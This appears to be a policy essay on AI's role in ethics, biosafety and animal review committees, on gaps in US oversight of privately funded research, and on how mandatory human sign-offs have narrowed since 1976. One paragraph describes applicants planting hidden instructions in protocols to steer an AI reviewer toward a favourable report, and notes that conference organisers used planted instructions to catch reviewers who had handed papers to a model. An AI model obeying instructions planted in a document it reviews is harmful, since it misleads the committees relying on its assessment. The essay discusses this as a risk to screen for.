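An ethics application may name the tribe or employer whose members will take part, a detail the published paper will leave out. An animal protocol may list room numbers and the staff who work there, which matters at institutions that animal-rights activists have threatened. A reviewer who pastes such a document into a public chatbot may break the institution's promises to those people. The institution can run a model on its own computers instead, but paying for the machines and specialists reduces the savings, and sensitive details can still leak through the system's logs.

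Committees will increasingly use AI to read AI-written protocols. If the applicant and the committee use models from the same company, both may overlook the same risk, just as a safety model cannot catch toxic molecules it has already passed. Human and AI scorers may also judge accuracy differently. In the dermatology test, the human scorers rated ChatGPT-o1 the most accurate, whereas the AI scorers rated it and DeepSeek R1 equally accurate.

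Applicants could also plant instructions in a protocol that tell a language model to give it a favorable report. Organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) planted instructions for language models in submitted papers, which helped them identify several hundred reviews by people who had given a paper to a model against the rules. A committee that relies on AI summaries would need to screen documents for such instructions before a model reads them.

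### Does the reviewer still judge?

Supporters argue that software can take over tedious checks and leave scarce experts more time for difficult cases. *AI-assisted peer review* (2026) makes this argument for scientific journals, where models can check whether a manuscript follows reporting guidelines, and the proponents Zhao describes make it for ethics boards. The argument is reasonable, particularly for biosafety committees that lack staff, but it holds only if institutions let their experts spend the saved time on difficult cases. A university could instead give each expert more protocols or employ fewer people.

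Human reviewers also miss many flaws without AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted flaws into papers. Only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find some of them. In another experiment, covering more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 conference, some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. About 27% of them revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised versions more informative.

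The opposing argument is that reviewers will come to accept whatever the draft recommends and sign without judging it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

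Reviewing a protocol takes longer than reading an X-ray, and a committee member may have days to reconsider. The most comparable large experiment is one that Kim and colleagues ran at ICML 2026, a conference with nearly 18,000 reviewers. They randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were somewhat longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them very slightly better.

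This suggests that limited help does little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when a reviewer starts from an AI-drafted verdict, since both policies prohibited that. The two groups' behavior also differed less than the rules required. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The true shares may be higher, because rule-breakers had little reason to answer. Many who admitted breaking the rules blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. A committee that lets members use AI to summarize protocols but not to judge them should expect some members to use it for both.

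It probably matters whether the AI reviews a protocol before or after people do. *Guidelines needed* suggests running the AI after people have finished their review, to find issues they overlooked and check their decision against earlier ones. In the interview *Chat-IRB*, one of the system's proposers describes using it to make a board reconsider or explain a decision that departs from precedent. Members would then form their own opinions before seeing the AI's, but this order saves no reading time and could add some.

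A committee could divide the work by how easily a person would notice a mistake. Software could check for missing signatures and wrong contact details before anyone reads the application, because those errors are easy to see and correct. For risks to volunteers, animals or staff, members could write down their own view before reading the AI's assessment. The committee could also occasionally insert a known fault into an AI draft and count how many reviewers catch it, to test whether they still read carefully. No committee seems to have published such a count.

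## Which experiments escape mandatory review?

In the United States, an experiment that needs a committee's approval in one building can need no approval in the building next door. The difference can depend on who pays for the work, which species it uses, who carries it out and where, and it often has little to do with the hazard. These gaps are separate from the exemptions that regulators wrote for low-risk work, and some of the gaps cover experiments that a university would send to its full committee.

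The FDA's rules on investigational new drug applications (INDs) and ethics boards (IRBs) are based on statute, and they apply to any company that tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States, regardless of who funds the trial.

### Private money

The NIH guidelines bind only institutions that receive NIH support for recombinant work. So a university that modifies a Risk Group 2 virus normally needs approval from its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), but no general federal rule requires a start-up funded only by investors to have such a committee.

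Some government laboratories are also outside the rules. *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, a notice from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, notes that the NIH guidelines do not cover all of the association's members.

The draft policy that NIH published in August would not close this gap, because it only encourages institutions without NIH funding to follow it. NIH asked the public for "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance" at these institutions. It can attach conditions to its grants, but it has no general power to license private laboratories.

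Other federal laws do apply to private laboratories. Anyone who wants to keep one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, called select agents, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. Certain experiments on them, such as making one resistant to a useful drug, need a government agency's approval in advance. Workplace safety rules cover staff who handle human blood or HIV. An Environmental Protection Agency rule lets a company do contained research on some industrial microbes without notifying the agency if a technically qualified person supervises the work and chooses the precautions.

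These laws leave large gaps. The main federal biosafety manual covers nearly every hazard, but it is advisory (Lingenfelter 2026, *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*). GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in January 2023 that the government did not oversee privately funded research, even work that enhances potential pandemic pathogens, unless the pathogens were select agents.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk research leaves this gap open. In a footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American entities. Institutions without federal funding that don't set up equivalent oversight may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later. This gives a company a real incentive to set up oversight if it hopes to sell to the government, but otherwise only a weak one.

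Even at a university that receives federal money, the policy bans only federal funding for the experiment. The university must look for such work paid for by other sources and report it once a year to its main federal funder, but the policy only encourages it to adopt procedures for stopping the work. Funding agencies must pass the information on to the White House, so the government may get its first regular count of privately funded high-risk projects, although only at institutions that also take federal money.

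The footnote leaves the rest to a working group of federal agencies assigned to explore regulation, legislation or other action on private research. The May 2025 executive order behind the policy had called for a strategy on research without federal funding and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in authority, both within 180 days. That deadline passed in November 2025. Neither document appears to be public, and the working group does not seem to have announced a proposal by early December 2026.

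### Mice, rats and birds

The Animal Welfare Act does not cover laboratory-bred mice, rats and birds. In 2000 the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating these animals, but in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the law. The act also excludes fish and other cold-blooded animals, including the zebrafish that many laboratories use to screen drugs.

A private company that uses only mice bred for research and takes no federal health money doesn't need an animal committee (IACUC). If it starts to use rabbits, it will need one, though the law still won't require the committee to review the work with mice. State cruelty laws may apply, but many of them make exceptions for research. Good laboratory practice rules would apply to a mouse safety study intended for the FDA, but their animal care requirements exist mainly to protect the data.

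Many companies set up a committee anyway. AAALAC International, a private body that inspects animal programs, accredits companies as well as universities and expects committees to oversee work with mice too. Customers and investors can insist on accreditation. A company that loses accreditation may lose business, but it has not broken a law.

Nobody knows how many animals this gap affects. The Department of Agriculture counted about 800,000 animals covered by the act in 2019, but there is no national count of mice and rats. Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, extrapolated from figures for 16 large institutions to estimate about 111 million mice and rats a year. Research groups disputed his method, and other estimates are as low as about 10 million. None of these figures separates animals at private companies from those at universities.

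In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company that wants to experiment on mice needs the same project authorization as a university, because the law protects all living vertebrates regardless of who funds the research.

### When one party designs, another runs and a third pays

An AI company may design an experiment that a contract laboratory runs for a client in another state or country. American rules assign responsibility to the operator, the sponsor or both.

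| Sign-off | Who is responsible for getting it |
|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | The institution that runs or sponsors the work, if it has NIH support for such research |
| Animal committee | The facility that uses the animals; an institution that pays with federal health money must also make sure the facility is covered |
| Good laboratory practice signatures | The laboratory that runs the study, once the client has told it that the rules apply |
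| Permission for a drug trial | The sponsor for the IND, and the investigators for ethics approval |

The table does not list the experiment's designer. These rules generally impose no requirements on an AI company that designs an experiment but neither sponsors nor runs it.

The NIH guidelines cover recombinant research "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution that has NIH support for such work. So a university with that support cannot avoid the guidelines by paying a private laboratory to do the project. The guidelines also apply if a start-up hires the university, because the work happens there. They normally don't apply if neither the client nor the laboratory has NIH support. It is less clear whether a university that buys a routine service, such as a standard test on a cell line, is sponsoring research.

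If an institution developed a gene therapy with NIH funds and then takes part in testing it in people, including through a contract, the guidelines apply even if a company pays for the trial. Merely supplying the therapy does not count as taking part.

The July policy requires investigators to name "key personnel", defined as individuals who contribute substantively to a project's scientific development or execution. An AI system would not qualify, even if it chose every experiment, because it is not an individual. The scientist who adopts its proposals remains responsible for them, and an employee of the AI company who helped plan the project might have to be named.

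Cloud laboratories, which are operated remotely, run experiments that customers submit as software instructions. The operator knows its equipment but may see only a list of materials and steps, without the purpose, which the customer knows. A biosafety committee needs to know both the purpose and the equipment to judge the risk. Operators have good commercial reasons to check their customers and orders, since a contaminated robot or a criminal investigation would be expensive. But no general federal law appears to require that check, beyond the rules on particular materials.

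Outsourced work can cross borders too. In 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that they had used synthetic DNA to rebuild horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct. Tonix, an American company, paid for the work to develop a vaccine. Recreating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes in the July policy, but a condition on American federal money would not have covered a Canadian laboratory with a private client. Canadian law requires a license for work with human pathogens regardless of who funds it, but a laboratory's license doesn't necessarily mean that a government official has judged each experiment.

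US funding does impose conditions on research abroad. Research that NIH supports in another country must follow that country's rules on recombinant work. If the country has none, an NIH-approved biosafety committee or an equivalent body must approve the research, and the host government must accept it in writing. Under the July policy, federal agencies may not fund life-science research in countries listed as a concern. If other foreign research could pose a threat and the host country's oversight is inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and whether the institution can make up for the inadequate oversight before funding the research.

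### Trials in places with lighter rules

A company can run its first human trial in a country where the regulator is less involved. Australia's notification scheme is the best-known example. Trials under it don't escape review, though, because an ethics committee must still approve them.

Special economic zones could allow more experiments to go ahead without mandatory review. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses in regulated industries choose another country's rules or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has tested a gene therapy there. Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera has disputed the claim that it must close.

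Companies that want to sell a drug in a large market gain less from running trials in such places. FDA accepts data from a foreign trial held without an IND only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee, and if FDA can inspect the site to check the data when necessary. A company that sells treatments directly to people who travel to a zone does not have to submit its data to FDA. There seems to be no reliable count of these trials, but the known ones are few and small.

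### Where the payer does not matter

In 1976 Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council halted some of the work, appointed a board of citizens to study the risks, and in February 1977 passed what is usually described as the country's first local law on recombinant DNA. The law made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city. A company there needs a city permit and a biosafety committee even if it has never received federal funding. Boston also requires a city permit for recombinant work.

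Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. Its success shows that mandatory biosafety review need not drive companies away, at least from a place where they badly want to be. It doesn't prove that the ordinance helped, because the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surely explains most of that success.

European law applies the same principle to whole countries. In Great Britain, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 bind universities and companies alike. The organization must assess the risk, take expert advice on the assessment, and notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before it first uses a site for this work. What happens next depends on the class of activity:

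- **Class 1 (no or negligible risk):** once the regulator has acknowledged the site, further class 1 work needs no new notification.
- **Class 2 (low risk):** the organization notifies the regulator of the activity. If the site is new to this class, it may have to wait up to 45 days.
- **Classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk):** the organization needs written consent. The regulator has up to 90 days, or 45 if it has already approved the site for such work.

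The time limits come from an EU directive on modified microorganisms, which still binds the member states. Separate rules in the EU and Britain require employers to notify the authorities before they first use natural human pathogens.

The British rules add very little delay for an AI system that designs enzyme variants in harmless *E. coli*. The company notifies the regulator once, and the system can then propose a new variant every day. The regulator doesn't examine each variant, but it knows the laboratory exists and can send an inspector. The same work at an American company without NIH money may require no biosafety notice to anyone.

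Mandatory review does not guarantee safety, even when it covers every experiment. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The government institute and private vaccine company that shared the site were both licensed to work with the virus. Investigators blamed the escape mainly on leaking drains.

### The laboratory in Reedley

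In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The fullest public account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

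The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen who was wanted in Canada and used a false name. His company sold Covid-19 tests but had no laboratory license and had not registered as a producer of medical waste. A worker told officials that the mice were engineered to catch and carry the Covid-19 virus. A veterinarian found 773 of the mice alive, in overcrowded and inhumane conditions, and 172 dead.

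CDC inspectors came in May 2023, after the local member of Congress intervened. They listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. They tested nothing, although many vials were unlabeled or marked in code and the local authorities offered to pay for testing. CDC concluded that there was no evidence of select agents. During the cleanup, local officials reported a freezer labeled "Ebola". No photograph of the label was available, and CDC staff did not remember seeing it. Contractors destroyed the freezer's contents, so nobody can now determine what they were.

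The committee found that no system existed to detect laboratories like this one. Zhu's company had bought pathogens from reputable American suppliers, which had no legal duty to check a buyer's identity unless the buyer ordered select agents. The committee noted that buyers in the United States must, by contrast, show photo identification for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine.

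The inquiry also found that officials were unsure of their powers, so part of the failure lay in how CDC used the authority it already had. According to Reedley's city manager, a CDC official told her that the agency could not legally test a vial unless its label named a select agent, even if a terrorist had removed the label. The committee disagreed, pointing out that CDC had tested suspected anthrax spores in 2001. The committee also found evidence that the company had imported infectious material without the required permit.

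A federal jury convicted Zhu in May 2026 on twelve counts covering conspiracy, wire fraud, adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and false statements to the FDA, according to The Business Journal's *Federal Jury Convicts Reedley Biolab Figure in COVID Test Fraud Scheme* (2026). None of the counts was for keeping pathogens without oversight. Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial, and sentencing was set for December 14, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

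Reedley is an imperfect example of the gap in biosafety review. Zhu was already ignoring rules on waste, buildings and medical devices, so he would probably have ignored a duty to form a biosafety committee too. The duty would have mattered more after Harper found the laboratory, because operating without a committee would have been a violation that some agency had to deal with. Checks on the sale of pathogens look more useful than committees for finding hidden laboratories, though Zhu, who had lived under an alias for years, might have evaded them.

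### Proposals to cover private research

The Reedley case prompted local and national proposals. In August 2023 the city council of nearby Fresno, where Zhu had run an earlier laboratory, gave initial approval to an ordinance on laboratory transparency. In October 2025 Jim Costa, who represents Reedley in Congress, introduced the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025*, which would require the federal health department to run a new program through its emergency preparedness office.

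In February 2026 Rep. Jim Costa and five other members asked for an immediate hearing on the bill (Rep. Jim Costa's office, 2026). By then authorities in Las Vegas were investigating another suspected laboratory. The FBI believes it may be linked to Reedley, according to a statement from one member's office (*Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*). The bill now has a Senate companion, but the legislation tracker LegiPlex shows no House action since the bill went to committee (*US Federal House Bill HB5747*, 2025).

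Other proposals would extend ordinary biosafety rules to everyone. ABSA International wants a single framework for assessing biological risk "regardless of funding source". Lingenfelter argues that every institution doing meaningful work with biological hazards should have the same basic duties, including assessing risk competently, employing trained staff and reporting serious incidents. Review would be more independent of the laboratory when the possible consequences were more serious.

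The argument for this is that a virus is equally dangerous whoever paid for it. The objections are practical. Somebody would have to find and inspect thousands of companies, which NIH is not set up to do. Requiring every company to form a full committee would burden start-ups that only clone harmless genes, with little benefit to anyone, and experienced biosafety staff are already scarce. Lighter requirements for low-risk work would address much of this. ABSA's lowest tier could require only registration, much like class 1 in Britain.

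A committee that a company appoints may also be too weak to stop the company. One commenter in ABSA's survey wanted a biosafety officer's warning to have legal force. Under this proposal, a company would need an outside regulator's approval to resume production after a major breach, so that managers could not overrule the safety officer.

### How large is the gap?

Industry's share of research spending gives a rough upper limit on how much research escapes review because it is privately funded. Research!America, an advocacy group, estimated that industry paid for about two-thirds of American medical and health research in 2020, and the federal government for about a quarter. But much of the industry money goes to clinical trials, which need an IND and an ethics board's approval, and some goes to universities bound by the NIH guidelines. Much of the rest pays for chemistry, computing or experiments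 that would also be exempt at a university.

Nobody has published a count of private laboratories that modify organisms or keep pathogens without a biosafety committee. Many companies follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and NIH accepts registrations from their committees. The closest measurement is from the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues, where voluntary review of research that could be misused was about half as common at companies as at universities. This result covers only that kind of review, so ordinary biosafety committees may be more common at companies than it suggests.

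Insurers, landlords, investors and buyers have reasons to ask about biosafety, and some surely do. We can only guess how often they ask and whether they would notice a committee that never meets.

Later filings with FDA cover few of the experiments. In the hypothetical case of the anti-inflammatory protein, only one of two hundred candidates went on to a formal safety study. A company that did all the early work itself could get that far without any outside body reviewing the other 199. FDA would then examine that one protein closely, but it would have little reason to ask how safely the company had handled the others.

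Very many experiments therefore probably go unreviewed, but a careful committee would probably have stopped few of them. The most important cases are the few in which a private laboratory works with a dangerous pathogen that is not a select agent, or makes such a pathogen more dangerous. The July policy says new legislation is needed for these experiments, and the annual reports it requires will not cover laboratories that take no federal money.

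## Would the law keep people approving experiments if it paid to remove them?

The law would probably keep people approving the riskiest experiments, such as first trials in volunteers, but it protects human approval of routine laboratory work much less. When review has become a burden, American regulators have usually kept the committees but required their review for fewer kinds of experiment.

### Why the law might hold

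Competition gives each laboratory a reason to drop voluntary human approval, even if all of them would rather keep it. A legal duty removes that reason by imposing the same delay on every competitor it covers. A laboratory can then gain only by breaking the rule, which pays if

S > p × L

A laboratory can expect to save money by illegally removing its human approvers only if the savings exceed the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose a university spends $4.5 million a year on its ethics board (IRB) and would risk $300 million in federal grants by operating without one. Obeying the rule is cheaper as long as the chance of being caught is above 1.5%. A drug company also has a strong reason to comply, because it cannot sell a new drug if the FDA rejects its data.

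LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the national panel that drafted the first rules on genetic engineering, makes a version of this argument in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH in the late 1970s. The federal government funded most of this research at the time, so scientists were likely to follow the rules because they could lose their funding if they didn't. NIH punished one prominent offender, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorization. The penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, his ability to win new ones.

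The threat is weaker than the example of the university suggests. NIH is unlikely to withdraw all of an institution's money, and inspections can be rare. *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (Gelsinger and Shamoo, 2008) cites a government report that FDA had inspected 1% of clinical study sites. If inspection were the only way to catch offenders, the loss would have to be at least 100 times the saving to deter them. The threat also doesn't affect companies without NIH money, which have grown in importance. According to Walters, industry's spending on health research tripled from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion between 1986 and 1995, while federal spending doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion.

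Nobody seems to have made the competition argument in detail for AI-proposed experiments. Recent papers on AI scientists, meaning systems that carry out much of the research process, mostly argue that people should keep making the important decisions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends human involvement in high-consequence actions, but expects this safeguard to come under pressure as AI becomes more capable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems should work within human institutions that can accept responsibility, and should gain autonomy only after they have proved reliable. A regulator who accepted that condition would have a reason to require less human approval as the systems improved.

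### Why it might not

A legal duty stops one laboratory from gaining an advantage by dropping approval, but a weaker rule would save all laboratories money, so they can lobby for it together. Countries also compete, and American officials already cite faster approvals in China and Australia as a reason to speed up first trials. National law does not bind foreign rivals, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls national regulation insufficient where models, cloud laboratories and collaborations cross borders.

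People can also keep signing off on experiments after they have stopped judging them carefully. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents generate ten thousand candidate materials and use simulations to cut the list to forty. A program picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. A person could think carefully about those two, but not about the original ten thousand. The paper cites a warning from Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of agent actions can overload overseers until review becomes routine approval. It proposes identifying the decisions that need human judgment, which would mean people stop reviewing the others.

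*Guidelines needed*, the January 2026 paper on AI in committee review, argues that a human in the loop is not enough, and that people must be in charge so that others can hold them accountable. But a committee member can be accountable for a decision they barely considered, especially if reviewers tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. Experts may also become scarce over the longer term. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks where the expertise to oversee AI scientists will come from if automation discourages people from taking advanced degrees. The law cannot ensure that any member of an animal committee (IACUC) has ever designed an experiment without AI, even though it can require the committee to include a veterinarian.

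### Do the rules require a human being?

None of the main American rules on these committees and signatures states that the approver must be human. Their wording mostly assumes it.

| Who approves | Deciding words | Does it have to be a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee (IBC) | At least five members; NIH's draft policy calls the required experts "individuals" | Almost certainly |
| Animal committee (IACUC) | At least one member must be a "Doctor of Veterinary Medicine" | Almost certainly |
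| Ethics board (IRB) | "at least five members, with varying backgrounds" | Almost certainly |
| Study director under good laboratory practice (GLP) | "the individual responsible for the overall conduct" of the study | Yes |
| Quality control unit in American drug manufacturing | "any person or organizational element" the firm designates | Unclear from these words alone |
| Qualified person in EU drug manufacturing | Must hold a "diploma, certificate or other evidence of formal qualifications" | Yes |
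| FDA, for a first trial in people | The application takes effect after thirty days without a hold | No one has to approve it |

American courts have already interpreted similar words in other laws. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in patent law means a human being, so an AI cannot be an inventor. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another appeals court held that only a human can be an author under copyright law. The copyright statute doesn't define "author", but its provisions on lifespans, heirs and signatures make sense only for people.

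A court could reason in the same way about ethics boards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2001) never describes board members as "human", but it requires institutions to consider their race, gender and cultural backgrounds, and close relatives of the institution's staff can't count as outside members. A language model has no gender or relatives, so these rules seem to be written for people. For records that go to FDA, a separate regulation requires each electronic signature to be "unique to one individual", which makes it hard for a company to let software sign a GLP report in the software's own name.

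The wording on the quality control unit is looser, since an automated department might count as an "organizational element". FDA settled the question for one company when it demanded a human reviewer in its April 2026 warning letter about AI-written documents. It could later take the opposite position without Congress changing the law.

These rules determine who must decide, but they set no minimum reading time and do not forbid members from adopting a computer's draft. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance for us to be able*, a guide from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), explains that an ethics board can meet when half its members plus one are present, including a nonscientist. An institution could satisfy that rule with members who had read only an AI summary.

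Regulators can also drop the requirement for approval instead of replacing the people who give it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waiver of IRB requirement* (2001), FDA may waive ethics review, on a sponsor's application, for specific activities or for "classes of research activities". A waiver for a class of trials would remove the need for a board's approval without requiring anyone to show that software can serve as a board member.

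### Genetic engineering, 1976 to 1982

NIH issued the first recombinant DNA guidelines in June 1976, after scientists warned of unknown dangers. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate this research, and none became law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them more easily than a regulation.

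NIH soon did so. A revision that took effect in January 1979 eased the precautions for experiments with *E. coli*, none of which had caused harm, and made institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), written for Congress's research service, describes the next steps. In January 1980, NIH let many investigators who used the K-12 strain notify only their local committee. In July 1981, it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether. About 80% of recombinant experiments used K-12, so in five years most of this research went from national oversight to requiring no review.

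In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell went further and proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Walters recalls that the supporters of such changes included some organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had called for caution. A working group rejected the voluntary code. In February 1982 RAC voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments.

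Scientists who found the rules too strict pressed NIH to relax them, and the lack of accidents gave NIH a reason to agree. Walters estimates that Asilomar and RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most. He considered the delay partly justified, but it still made some early advocates of caution want to abolish mandatory rules.

### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

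The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) at first reviewed every proposed gene therapy trial at institutions with NIH funding for recombinant research, and NIH's director gave the official approval. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), large numbers of similar protocols strained this process in the early 1990s. This is the closest precedent for a large influx of AI-proposed experiments. NIH tried a faster procedure in 1993, then agreed with FDA in 1995 to limit public review to novel trials.

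In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish RAC, observing that it "has continuously relinquished oversight" of parts of the field as they matured. After public resistance, NIH kept the committee but ended its role in approving individual trials. A gene therapy trial still needed FDA's permission and the approval of the local IRB and IBC.

Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 in September 1999, four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a metabolic disorder that he controlled with drugs and a low-protein diet. The trial tested the therapy's safety and was not meant to help him. The researchers had not promptly told FDA about serious side effects in two earlier patients, according to *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), an article in the history of science magazine Distillations. They also had not told Gelsinger about those patients, or about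 two monkeys that had died after high doses of similar viruses.

FDA and NIH then disclosed that 691 volunteers in gene therapy trials had died or fallen ill over the previous seven years. The rules required researchers to report these cases promptly, but they had done so for only 39. The treatments did not necessarily cause all 691 cases. Still, when NIH called parts of the field mature in 1996, it was relying on a safety record that lacked most of the required prompt reports.

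After Gelsinger's death, FDA suspended human research at the university's gene therapy institute, and FDA and NIH tightened monitoring, increased inspections and created a new reporting system. NIH's director set up a working group, which produced *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects*. In 2000 NIH moved RAC's public reviews ahead of the local committees' reviews so that the committees could use RAC's advice, but it did not restore RAC's power to approve trials. That power might not have saved Gelsinger, since RAC had approved his trial in 1995.

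Regulators began relaxing the rules again once memories had faded and treatments had improved. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes a 2016 change that had IRBs and IBCs use three criteria to decide whether a trial needed RAC's attention. NIH reports that about 20% of trials submitted to IBCs had historically gone through public RAC review, and that only 1% met the new criteria.

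By 2018, FDA had approved its first three gene therapies. *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* (Mezher, 2018) reported that FDA's commissioner and NIH's director had written that there was no longer a compelling need for the extra review. NIH formally proposed the change in *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), objecting to duplicate reporting that other clinical research did not face. The proposal drew 43 public comments, some for and some against, according to the medical journalist Melinda Young.

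In April 2019, NIH stopped registering and reviewing gene therapy trials. It renamed RAC and told it to advise on new biotechnologies instead. By then RAC was reviewing hardly any trials, so ending its reviews removed much less oversight than it would have in 1996. FDA, the IRB and the IBC kept their roles.

### Research on people

Most federal agencies apply the Common Rule to the research on people that they fund. HHS began revising the rule in July 2011, and institutions did not have to comply with most of the new version until January 2019. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) aims to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity" and to protect participants better. The agencies estimated that over ten years the revision would produce about $1.9 billion in benefits and $528 million in costs.

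The new rule created more categories of exempt research, some of which still need a limited IRB review of privacy safeguards. It also ended yearly review for most studies that had qualified for expedited review, and for studies that were only analyzing data or following patients through their ordinary care. Riskier research still needs IRB approval before it starts, and the FDA's separate rule requires yearly review of drug trials.

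After receiving more than 2,100 comments, the agencies dropped several proposals to widen protection, including plans to cover some clinical trials without federal funding and to require consent for research on anonymous tissue samples. When they delayed the rule for six months in 2018, they let institutions adopt three of its "burden-reducing provisions" immediately, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). Institutions could therefore ease some requirements before the new protections became compulsory.

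The 2015 proposal had also included an "exemption decision tool", software to help determine whether a study was exempt from ethics board review. Commenters objected that they could not judge a tool they had not seen, and the final rule did not adopt the proposed requirements for how institutions decide on exemptions. Still, the government had been willing to consider giving software a role in those decisions.

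NIH made a narrower change in January 2026. *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans (BESH) Will No Longer Be Considered Clinical* (2026) says that experiments on volunteers no longer count as clinical trials if they investigate basic biology or behavior without an immediate medical use. One example might be a study of how lost sleep affects memory. Researchers no longer have to register these studies or report their results in the public trials database, but the rules that protect participants still apply, including ethics review. NIH gave administrative burden as one reason for the change. Because the change removed a disclosure requirement rather than an approval, it provides little evidence about whether human sign-offs last.

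### Which kind of change is common?

A government can abolish a sign-off, require it for fewer experiments, give the decision to someone else, or shorten the wait for it.

| Change | Abolition | Narrower scope | Delegation | Faster clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering, 1979–82 | Voluntary code rejected | K-12 work exempt | From NIH to local committees | None |
| Gene therapy, 1993–97 | RAC lost its approval role | Public review only for novel trials | Main responsibility to FDA | Accelerated review |
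| Gene therapy, 2016–19 | National case-by-case review ended | Three criteria for RAC review | Local committees chose what to refer | None |
| Common Rule, 2017–19 | Some yearly reviews ended | New exemptions | One board for studies at several sites | None |
| Clinical trial definition, 2026 | None | Basic experiments no longer count | None | None |

Regulators narrowed the scope of review in every case, and they abolished a review entirely only where other people would still examine the same study. For an individual scientist, though, an exemption can have the same effect as abolition. After July 1981, a researcher who put an ordinary gene into E. coli K-12 needed nobody's approval, even though the biosafety committee still existed.

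Workload, delay or duplication helped to start all five changes, but these burdens were not enough to end the mandatory rules in 1981 or abolish RAC in 1996. Regulators also wanted evidence, or at least to believe, that the experiments were safe or that someone else was checking them. Scandal created pressure for more oversight, but after Gelsinger's death it led to more monitoring and reporting and did not restore the approval requirement that had been removed.

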